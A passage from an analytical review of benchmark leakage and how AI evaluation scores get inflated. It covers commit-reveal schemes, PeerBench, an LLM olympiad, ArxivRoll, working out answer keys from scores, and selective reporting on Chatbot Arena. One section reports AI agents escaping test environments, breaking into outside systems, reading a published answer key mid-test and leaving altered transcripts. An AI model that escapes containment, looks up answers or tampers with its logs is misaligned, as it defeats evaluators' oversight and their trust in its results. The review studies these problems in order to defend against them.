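(The paper also contains a slip that could mislead anyone planning such a system. It gives 28 as the number of evaluators needed for a margin of error of 4 points at 80% confidence. By its own formula, which assumes the worst case, the number is about 720, and 28 evaluators give a margin of 20 points.)

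A better reason to have many evaluators is that readers may suspect a single one of inventing its results. Extra runs ease that suspicion only if unconnected laboratories do them. The experiment couldn't test this benefit because one team simulated all the evaluators.

### Committing to a score before revealing it

If evaluators could see each other's scores, the last one to report could copy the median and collect the reward without running anything. Step 3 prevents this with a method called commit-reveal.

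Suppose an evaluator's score is 85. Publishing a hash of "85" would reveal it, because anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and find the match. The evaluator therefore adds a secret random salt and publishes the hash of "85-q7Vx2m" (a real salt would be longer). After everyone has published a hash, the evaluator reveals the score and the salt, and anyone can hash them to check. To switch to 84, the evaluator would have to find another salt that produced the same hash, which is practically impossible. The salt here stays secret until the score is revealed, whereas in Bricman's hashed answer keys it was the question itself, so it only slowed attackers down.

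In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) use commit-reveal to address a different problem, which is that a language model judging another's answers may favour a name it recognises. In their protocol, the judge publishes a hash of its score before it learns which model wrote the answer. They built this on a test version of a blockchain.

Their experiment concerns this bias, not leakage. Seven models graded answers by three models to 58 questions, once without the author's name and once with it. Half the questions were factual, and the rest were about politics or preferences. In one case, GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M's answers about the chip war 7 points higher when the author was named. But only three of the 36 judge-author pairs in the two summary tables have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. Pardasani and Singh call the study a pilot, and it is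 weak evidence even for the bias.

The protocol proves that the judge fixed its score before the name appeared on the blockchain. But the judge might already have identified the author, either from the author's style, as Pardasani and Singh point out, or because the operator supplied the name. Commitments to secret tests have the same limitation, since a published hash shows that nobody has changed the test, but someone could still have read it.

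### PeerBench

InfiCoEvalChain has many people run the same test. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose that many people also write the tests. They want AI evaluation to work more like the SAT, with secret questions and supervised conditions, and have built a prototype called PeerBench.

A contributor writes a private test and a program to score it, and the system records a commitment to both. The contributor runs the test on every registered model and calculates the scores. At least three reviewers then rate the test's quality from −1 to 2, based on a small random sample. The test joins a pool of live tests until the system retires it and publishes it in full, with the models' answers and the scoring records. Anyone can then check it against the commitment. In the full design, contributors and reviewers also pay a deposit, which they lose if they misbehave.

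A test's weight in the final ranking is

0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100),

or zero if that comes out negative. A test with a quality of 1 from a newcomer with no reputation has a weight of 0.7. A test with a quality of 0 from someone with a reputation of 200 has a weight of 0.6, so an established contributor's mediocre test counts for nearly as much as a newcomer's decent one.

Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see others' earlier ratings, so the easiest way to earn reputation is to copy those ratings. Commit-reveal would fix this, but the prototype applies commitments to the tests and not to the reviews.

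PeerBench still relies on a central coordination server, which manages the uploads, assigns the reviewers, stores the records and publishes the rankings. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the tests stay out of training data only if contributors are honest, since a dishonest one could sell a test to a model developer. They hope to catch this by comparing a model's scores on different contributors' tests, because a model would do suspiciously well on a test its developer had bought. But a model can also do well on one person's test because it is good at that subject.

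### More copies of the test

Adding evaluators protects readers against a host that lies about the scores, but it also makes a secret test more likely to leak. Suppose each evaluator holds the whole test and has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is 2% with a single host, but it rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, with ten evaluators and to 45% with thirty.

Dividing the test among evaluators limits how much a leak exposes. If each question goes to only three of the ten evaluators, the chance that something leaks is still 18%, but the chance for any particular question is about 6%, and a single careless evaluator exposes only 30% of the test. PeerBench divides the material further because each contributor writes a separate test. Its reviewers see their samples as images so that they can't copy the text, but this gives little protection because current models can read images.

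InfiCoEvalChain therefore makes most sense for public benchmarks, where the evaluators have no hidden answers to leak. For a private test, three or four evaluators with good security would probably be better than thirty unknown ones, because a few independent results are enough to detect an invented score.

### Four meanings of "decentralised"

Researchers use "decentralised" for several arrangements that have little in common.

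| System | What many parties do | What stays in one place |
|---|---|---|
| DEP | Host their own benchmarks | Each answer key, on its author's server |
| InfiCoEvalChain | Run the same test on the same model | Nothing secret, since the benchmarks are public |
| PeerBench | Write and review the tests | Coordination and records |
| Community Evals | Report scores | The website that displays them |

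Of these approaches, letting many people report scores has the least to do with leakage. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, papers, model pages and evaluation platforms often give different scores for the same model, so its system lets anyone report a score, starting with four benchmarks. The system runs on Git, which records every change, according to InfoQ. A guide by EvalEval, the project behind the EveryEvalEver database, says that both developers and outsiders can submit scores for a model. Results sent through an organisation's own account get a checkmark on EvalEval's site.

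The checkmark confirms only who reported a score, which may still be wrong. Community reporting makes it easier to notice when two evaluators disagree, but contamination inflates a model's score just as much whoever reports it.

### An olympiad for language models

The second proposal accepts that somebody has to host the test, but limits how long everyone has to take the host's word for it. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, take the International Mathematical Olympiad as their model. Contestants know the rules and prepare broadly, but they see the problems only on the day. An olympiad for language models would work as follows:

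1. The organisers publish a syllabus with the input and output formats, the time limits and the scoring rules.
2. Outsiders propose tasks. A small committee selects and edits them, locks them in an encrypted archive and publishes the archive's hash.
3. Developers freeze their entries. They either hand over the model or, if it is closed, promise not to change it during the test.
4. The organisers run every entry with the same software and settings.
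5. They publish the rankings, then the tasks and the scoring code.

Parts of this approach are old. Cruz and Aji point out that SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing contests, releases its test data only while a contest is under way. But SemEval contestants know the type of task months in advance and can build a system for it, whereas the olympiad would keep even the types of task secret.

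Using each question only once also reduces the harm from sending test questions to hosted models. The model's owner still receives the questions, but by the time it could train on them, they will no longer be used for rankings. This approach is much simpler than using an enclave.

Freezing entries also prevents developers from inflating their results by picking the best of many scores, because each developer in the olympiad has to choose one entry before seeing any scores. The company that tested 27 private variants on a leaderboard could publish the best result. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had varied with a standard deviation of 1.67 points, the best would have beaten the average by more than 3 points through luck alone.

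Publishing a test after use lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two had made the same number on the original. In the olympiad, such a correction would come after the first rankings, which the organisers could then recalculate.

The design still relies on the committee to keep the tasks secret. The hash shows that nobody replaced a task after the entries came in, but a committee member could have shown the tasks to a friend at an AI company. Cruz and Aji would bar people who set tasks from entering models, or at least keep the two groups strictly apart.

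Closed models are harder to supervise because organisers can't tell whether the promised version is answering, or whether it is getting help from a search engine or a second model. Cruz and Aji suggest ranking closed models separately and repeating some questions to see whether the answers change. This could reveal an unstable system, but not one that cheats the same way each time.

A first event would have only 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. More questions per task would reduce the noise in each task's score, but the ranking could still depend heavily on which few tasks the committee picked. Cruz and Aji recommend publishing a score for each task, so readers could at least see when one task decided the ranking. The paper proposes the event but reports no trial, so nobody knows whether enough people would write good tasks.

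### Tests built from new papers

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArxivRoll, which generates its questions automatically and so doesn't need task writers. Every six months, a program builds a new test from recent arXiv papers in eight fields, from mathematics to economics. The researchers run each test once, then publish it and don't use it as a private test again. They compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each secret key only once.

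The program takes a passage from a paper and makes one of three kinds of question. The model has to put shuffled sentences in the right order, choose the sentences that fill the gaps, or choose the sentence that comes next. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

There is some evidence that the test measures ability. Liang and colleagues generated it 32 times from the same papers, and one model's scores had a standard deviation below one point. Rankings on the three kinds of question correlated at 0.61 to 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, which are based on people's votes.

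#### The gap between public and private scores

Liang and colleagues use the private test to estimate how far public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. For a public score P and a private score Q in the same field, the gap is

2(P − Q) / (P + Q),

which is the difference divided by the average. A model with 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one has a gap of 0.67. The full measure adds a second term of the same form for benchmarks that have no counterpart. For 14 models, it ranged from 0.48 to 1.41. The Qwen and Phi families had the largest values, which Liang and colleagues describe as overestimation of more than 100%.

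These figures measure leakage poorly because the two sides test different skills. The public side consists mainly of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge, while the private side tests whether a model can reassemble a text. A model that had never seen either could easily do better on one than the other.

Many of the private scores also seem to reflect formatting problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got only 3% to 6% of the next-sentence questions right, depending on the field, which is far worse than guessing. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 34% to 39%. Liang and colleagues cut answers off after 50 tokens and counted only exact matches, so a model that began with an explanation could be cut off before it gave its answer. If this reduced a model's private score to 5% and the model scored 80% on MMLU, its gap would be 1.76 even without a leak.

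The same problem affects later editions. On the 2025 edition, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 44.3%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.2%. On the 2026 edition, Kimi K2.6 came first with 70.8%, but that score covers only the 7.9% of questions it answered. Among the models that answered almost every question, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 54.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.4%. These differences are too small to rank the three models, given standard errors of 1.5 points.

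Even the secrecy is partial, because the test is built from papers that are already public. A model that has trained on a paper may have memorized which sentence comes next. This is derivative leakage. Liang and colleagues built their 2024 edition from papers posted between April and September of that year and ran it on models released well into 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet. Those models could have trained on the papers. The test avoids this leakage only for models whose training data ends before the papers appeared.

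Old editions of ArxivRoll would be much better than MMLU as the public side of the comparison, because they contain the same kinds of question as new editions. If a model did clearly better on a published edition than on a new one, there would be good reason to suspect leakage. Liang and colleagues plan to add expired editions to the public side.

### Comparing scores over time

According to Wohnig and colleagues, the fairest possible test would be written before the models came out, kept secret, given to every model at the same time, and never reused. They admit that this requires a constant supply of good questions and makes models from different rounds hard to compare. PeerBench's prototype therefore scores new models immediately on the live pool of tests. A company's new model may then face questions that its previous model has already answered and that the company could have kept. The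 new model's score becomes fair only after the system has retired those tests.

A single research team regularly renews LiveBench with questions from recent sources. This slows leakage, but the benchmark lasts only as long as the team keeps writing questions, and the questions can leak between updates. ArxivRoll generates its questions by program, which solves the supply problem but makes the tasks rather artificial.

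Giving some old models each new test partly solves the comparison problem. If their scores stay the same, the new test is probably about as hard as the last one. ArxivRoll's results allow a rough check of this kind. Ten small open models took both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and each scored within one point of its earlier result. But most of them scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that is guessing will get the same score however hard the test is. Of two stronger models, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 40.5% to 37.6%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 28.4% to 33.9%.

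Better reference models would score well above chance and well below 100%. They should also have open weights, so that evaluators can keep an exact copy and run it on every new edition. A closed model is less suitable because its owner can change or withdraw it before the next test is ready.

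## What still leaks when the answers are hidden

Most alternatives to a public answer key try to keep the correct answers from model developers, at least until the test is over. A developer can't train a model on answers it has never had, so hiding them would have prevented the leak that let ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base write out OpenBookQA's questions with their answers. But a score can still be too high for other reasons. A developer can write its own answers to questions it has seen, work out the hidden answers from the scores it gets back, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. An agent may also find a copy of the answers during the test.

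### Questions that somebody else can answer

Anyone who has a benchmark's questions can have people or a stronger model answer them, then train a model on those answers. Keeping the answer key on a server or publishing it as hashes doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model scores 60% on OpenBookQA, and its developer pays people to answer the 500 test questions. People score about 92%, so a model that memorises their answers will also score about 92%, without knowing any more science.

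A model trained like this can't do better than whoever wrote its key. That limits the damage at the top of a ranking, where there may be no stronger model to copy from, but the developer can still hire experts. If a benchmark had 100 problems and each took an expert three days at $1,000 a day, a new key would cost $300,000, which would deter a university group but not a large AI company.

This can also happen without anyone meaning to cheat. A company that trains on logged prompts may have its strongest model write the answers to them. If some of the prompts are benchmark questions, the company's training data will contain an approximate answer key that nobody there knows about.

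Some evidence that exposed questions matter comes from Chatbot Arena, a test without an answer key. People enter a prompt on its website, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A company that hosts its own model receives all the prompts sent to it. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change had little effect on other tasks.

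LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Although the experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters, it does show that training on prompts from the same source as a test can raise the score a lot. But the models may have learned only what kind of answer does well, which would be closer to benchmaxxing than to a leak of particular questions.

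The main remedies are to run the evaluation in an enclave, which keeps the questions from the model's owner, and to use each question only once, as in the proposed olympiad.

### Working out the key from the scores

If a server reports whether each answer is correct, three submissions can reveal the whole answer key to a test with four options per question. The evaluator submits A for every question, then B, then C. The results show which answers are A, B or C, and the rest must be D. This works for any number of questions and doesn't require a model.

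DEP's optional detailed results could include a mark for each question, and Peng and colleagues describe no limit on submissions. If a benchmark author turned these marks on, anyone who wanted the answer key could work it out through repeated submissions.

Recovering the key takes more submissions if the server returns only the total score. Suppose the evaluator again starts with A for every question, then changes one answer at a time. On the hawk question, changing A to B leaves the score unchanged, so neither is right. Changing B to C raises the score, so the answer is C. If the score had stayed the same again, the answer would have been D. Each question takes at most two submissions, so a test with n questions takes at most 2n + 1 including the first, or 1,001 for OpenBookQA.

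Changing several answers at once can reduce this number, but no method can guarantee recovering the whole key in fewer than 112 submissions. The key to 500 four-choice questions contains 1,000 bits, and each submission returns a total with 501 possible values, which gives at most about 9 bits.

The attack is faster when a test reports a separate score for each part, because the evaluator can change one answer in every part at once. If the largest of C-Eval's 52 subjects had 250 questions, 501 submissions at the permitted five a day would have revealed the whole answer key in about 100 days.

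Scores based on probabilities can reveal even more. In some machine learning competitions, contestants submit the probability that each answer is "yes". The organiser returns the log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A contestant can choose probabilities that make each item contribute a different amount. For three items, the probabilities 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982 have log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of 1, 2 and 4. The total loss is then a known constant minus

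y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃,

where y is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". If this sum is 5, the first and third answers are "yes" and the second is "no".

The amounts double with each item, so this simple version soon reaches the limits of numerical precision. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes how to infer the answers in batches, even when the organiser scores only a fixed part of the test. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) proves that a single score can reveal every answer under many common scoring rules. Most language model benchmarks only count correct answers, which makes them less vulnerable.

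A contestant can climb a leaderboard without seeing the answer key by using the scores of earlier submissions. *The Ladder*, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an attack in which the contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. The vote combines their small advantages over chance. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 random submissions would raise the score from 50% to about 71%, but the contestant would still get only 50% on new questions.

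### Limiting what the scores give away

The simplest remedy is to return only the total score and limit the number of submissions. At five a day, the 1,001 submissions for OpenBookQA would take about 200 days. A quota doesn't help if the server marks each question, because an evaluator then needs only three submissions and can make them in one day. A quota also fails if one person can open many accounts, so the server has to verify who is submitting.

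Rounding the scores is less useful. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, but their attack provably works even when the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 500 questions, that is about 4.5 percentage points. Coarser rounding would hide most of the differences that people look for on a leaderboard.

Kaggle gets much better protection from a second set of test items that counts only for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a test with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the visible score. The attack inflated that score, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

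A final set loses this advantage if the organisers keep reporting scores on it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a rule, also called the Ladder, that makes the visible score leak less about the hidden answers. If a new score beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, η, the server publishes it rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the server shows the previous best again. With a previous best of 70% and a margin of 2 points, a submission that scores 71.4% gets 70% back, while one that scores 73.4% gets 74%.

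This removes most of the information the attack relies on. Out of 1,000 random submissions, about 500 score better than chance, but only seven or eight would set a new record, even if any improvement counted. The contestant can't tell which of the others scored better than chance.

With k submissions and n questions, the published score is very likely to be close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. The error is at most on the order of

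(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

If the server published every score, the error could grow with √(k/n). Doubling the number of submissions therefore matters far less under the Ladder.

However, the guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. For 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the full formula in the paper allows an error of about 45 percentage points on 500 questions, and 7.5 points even on 100,000. This is a worst case, and the rule did much better in practice. It showed only a small bias under the simulated attack. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, only a few places in the top ten changed.

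The Ladder also depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant has.

#### Leaderboards with many scores

Many leaderboards report separate scores for several tasks, so there are many ways for an entry to be the best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the Ladder's protection. For a fixed number of tasks, the number of questions needed grows with log k, as it does for a single score. But once the number of tasks reaches some multiple of log k, the number of questions needed grows with √k in the worst case.

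They tested this with an attack on saved results from four collections of benchmarks. Each fake entry was a router that used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. In one version, the attacker saw an entry's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw an entry's score on every task, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker then combined the successful routers into a final one by majority vote. The table gives the share of 250 trials in which this final router came first on the hidden test but not on a separate set of questions.

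| Benchmark collection | Only overall records shown | Task scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

Adding a margin of half a percentage point, as the Ladder would, reduced the rate on HELM Capabilities to 8.4% with overall scores but only to 66.8% with task scores. A quota would work better, because at five submissions a day the attack would take more than a year on LiveBench, where it used 2,048 submissions, and about 18 years on each of the others, where it used 32,768.

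These experiments show what a determined attacker could do, but ordinary use of a leaderboard seems to cause much less harm. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, and they don't claim that the problem they describe arises in normal model development. But AI companies have more to gain from a high score than most Kaggle contestants. A server that returns only totals, requires a login and has a strict quota is probably safe enough for most benchmarks, but a server that returns marks for each question is not.

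### Publishing the best of many entries

A developer can also inflate a score without learning anything about the key. It tests many variants of a model and publishes the one that happens to do best. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each would get 70% of all possible questions of this kind right. On a test with 500 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points.

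If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. The developer can expect to publish a score of about 74%, which is 4 points too high. Neither hiding the key nor using an enclave prevents this if the developer sees the scores before choosing.

Variants of one model usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the gain. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses correlations of 0.42, 0.56 and 0.71 as illustrations, which would reduce the gain of 4.1 points to 3.1, 2.7 and 2.2. By the paper's measure, 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones.

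The correlation also depends on how the leaderboard calculates its score. In one family of small Qwen models, it was about 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions from MMLU and GSM8K, but 0.46 when they used the simple average of the two benchmark scores. GSM8K has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so it accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the models agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU. Giving a small benchmark the same weight as a large one therefore increases the effect of luck on the score.

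On a crowded leaderboard, small gaps between models may be a bigger problem than selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on an old version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to establish that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming nobody had picked the best of several variants.

#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Singh and colleagues identified these variants from the website's voting records, and counted 43 when they included its separate leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10 private variants over the same period, and academic laboratories had none. A company could publish the score of the variant it preferred and keep the others secret.

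To see how much this could help, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores is taking advantage of that noise.

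LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures are inconsistent, and LMArena points out that they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

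A rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes per model, chance gives a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. If a company gains much more than that, its variants probably differ in quality, and part of the gain is real. But even 14 points can matter when four models fall within a 17-point range.

The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues write that only a few preferred companies seemed to know about private testing. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and every developer could use it. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own policy and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

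The website, now called Arena, still lets every provider test several variants in private. Under its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested this way has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. This is a good remedy, because the new votes played no part in the provider's choice of which variant to release. But prompts are still exposed, because Arena gives providers the conversations from their private tests "to help them improve their models".

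A benchmark with fixed questions gets no fresh votes, so a variant that scores well on those questions by luck will probably do so on every run. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard organisers ask developers how many candidates they tested and how they chose them, or confirm the result on new questions. Organisers would have trouble checking the declared number, but they can at least count submissions if developers have to log in to a server to submit. They can't do this when developers have the answer key and score their own models. A final set of questions also works if each developer has to choose one entry before seeing any scores on that set.

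### Answers within an agent's reach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that models had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). In August, the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had also reached the internet during a cybersecurity test run on the UK AI Security Institute's software. There it read the published answer key (The Next Web, 2026). Kimi K3 did not hack anyone, and Chivers (2026) notes in *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* that the answers were freely available online.

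Kimi K3 could not have found that key so easily if it had been secret. But somebody has to keep a copy for scoring, and hiding the key helps only if the agent can't reach any copy. The author's server has one, and there may be others in scoring programs, old logs and results files. If the questions are public, somebody else may have posted solutions, even though the author never released the key.

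Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the OpenAI case as the theft of exam answers from Hugging Face. Investigators dispute this account, but a model that can break into another company's servers could presumably also break into a benchmark author's. An evaluator can reduce the risk by shutting down the agent's environment before loading the answer key on a separate machine. This doesn't work for benchmarks such as EdgeBench, which give the agent feedback during the task.

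Evaluators also can't rely only on the record of what the agent did. Angulo and colleagues report that investigators of the July incident found altered transcripts, and therefore recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately.

An agent that finds a hashed key to a multiple-choice test can quickly guess the answers, but an agent that copies the randomised key of Ishida and colleagues will be detected.

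### Which designs close which routes

No single design closes all the routes, though an olympiad held inside an enclave would probably come closest. In the table, "open" means that the design alone does nothing about the problem.

| Design | Model's owner sees the questions | Key worked out from scores | Best of many entries | Answers found during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public answer key | Open | Key is already public | Open | Open |
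| Author's server, marks for each question | Open | Open | Open | Reduced, since there are fewer copies |
| Author's server, totals only, with a quota and a final set | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed on the final set | Reduced, since there are fewer copies |
| Hashed answers | Open | Open if answers are easy to guess | Open | Open if answers are easy to guess |
| Randomised answers (CapBencher) | Open | Key is public, but heavy use sets off an alarm | Open below the cap | Heavy use sets off an alarm |
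| Zero-knowledge proofs (P⁴Bench) | Open | No key needed for scoring | Open | No key needed, but other software may solve the task |
| Secure enclave | Closed if the evaluator can check all the code | Depends on which results leave the enclave | Open | Reduced if the enclave has no internet access |
| Many evaluators of a public test (InfiCoEvalChain) | Open | Key is already public | Open | Open |
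| One-time test with frozen entries (LLM Olympiad) | Mostly harmless, since the questions are used once | Closed, since scores come after the last entry | Closed for official entries | Open unless the organisers isolate the agent |

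## Whether a secret test can be reproduced and trusted

Hiding the answers to a test makes its scores harder to inflate, but also harder to check. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 80% on a science test. Another evaluator may want to rerun the test on the same model to see whether it scores about 80% again. An auditor may want to re-mark the company's original outputs to confirm that they earn 80%. A scientist may want to check the test itself, including whether the answer key is right and whether a model that scores 80% is good at science.

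If a test is fully public, anyone can rerun it, read the questions and check the marking. If the answer key is kept on a server, outsiders can still read the questions, and can rerun the test for as long as the server exists, but only the operator can see the key and check the marking. If the questions are secret too, every check depends on the host. Passing one check is also little evidence that a test would pass the others, since a test with many errors in its answer key can still produce the same score every time.

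### What a server standardises

A benchmark server such as DEP's makes reruns easier because it gives every evaluator the same prompts and scoring. Results therefore can't differ because only one evaluator asked for step-by-step reasoning or only one marked "C." as wrong.

The client generates the answers, so the server doesn't control the temperature, the maximum response length, the model's access to tools or the number of attempts. An evaluator could run the model five times, submit the most common answer to each question, and describe the result as a single run.

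The evaluator also chooses the exact version of the model. Peng and colleagues say they tested "GPT-5o-nano", a name OpenAI doesn't seem to have used (they probably meant GPT-5 nano). They also tested Qwen-Plus, a hosted service whose underlying model Alibaba can replace. Anyone repeating these runs would have to guess the first model and might get a different version of the second.

A host can document most of this without revealing its test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt and links to the code. A model may use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. It can run Python for 30 seconds at a time, with fixed versions of eight named libraries. Readers can open the complete logs for the public problems. Another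 evaluator could rebuild everything except the secret problems.

### Which model wrote the answers

When a server scores only submitted text, the benchmark's organizers can't verify whether the answers came from the named model, a stronger model or a team of students. They can ask for logs, but a cheater could forge those too.

The simplest remedy is for the benchmark's host to run the model. If the weights are open, the host can publish a hash of them that anyone can check against the public files. If the model is available only through an API, the host can send the questions itself, which stops the submitter from editing the answers. But the model's owner then sees the questions, and the host has to trust the owner about which model replied.

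Rerunning a sample of the test is enough to catch large exaggerations. Suppose a developer submits answers that score 90% for a model that really scores 60%. If the host runs the model on 50 randomly chosen questions, it should expect about 30 correct answers, give or take 3.5, instead of 45. A three-point exaggeration would go unnoticed. The host also needs access to the model. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, keeps part of its test private, but its safeguards apply "only for entries we can re-run".

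A zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation, or attestation from an enclave, would rule out a person typing the answers, but the developer could still test a special version of the model that customers never get.

### Wrong answers in a secret key

FrontierMath also shows how long errors can remain in a secret test. Until June 2026 it had 350 problems, of which 12 were public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the main dataset to February 2025 and the hardest 50 problems to July 2025. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

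If a third of the old FrontierMath answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored only about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch AI's posts, which report that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore fairly good for comparing models, but much worse for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

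Outside readers can find mistakes in problems that are public. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how one reader noticed a meaningless formula in the first public example. The problem's author confirmed the error but disputed that the whole problem was nonsense.

These problems are unusually hard to write and check, so secrecy isn't the only reason for the errors. Public tests have errors too. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that an analysis of thousands of test items found as many as one in 20 to be invalid.

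That analysis relied on patterns in the scores. If weak models get a question right and strong models get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that up to 84% of the questions flagged by such statistics had real errors, such as a wrong key, ambiguous wording or a scoring bug. The host of a secret test can use this method without showing anyone the questions. It could also publish the marks for each question, identified only by number, so that outsiders could run the same check. If the questions were public, these marks would help people work out the key. The method can't find a wrong answer in the key if every model fails the question, because all the models then get the same mark. This was true of almost every FrontierMath question when the best models solved less than 2% of them.

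Errors in the answer key can also help expose a leak. If a model gives the key's wrong answer while other models agree on the right one, it has probably seen the key.

Correcting a test creates a new version of it, so each score needs a version number. Epoch AI put dates in the names of its old datasets, kept the old results online and calculated new scores for a selection of notable models. Nobody can correct a model's old score if the host hasn't kept its outputs and the owner has withdrawn the model. Closing the server is a bigger problem, because nobody can then mark old outputs unless the answers are released. C-Eval's team released its answers when it stopped maintaining the ranking.

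### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors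 that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admits that it should have done so more systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch AI and OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to train on the material. He added that OpenAI employees had publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out". OpenAI has also denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. A promise not to train on the problems would not rule this out, because a developer could still use them to choose between versions of a model.

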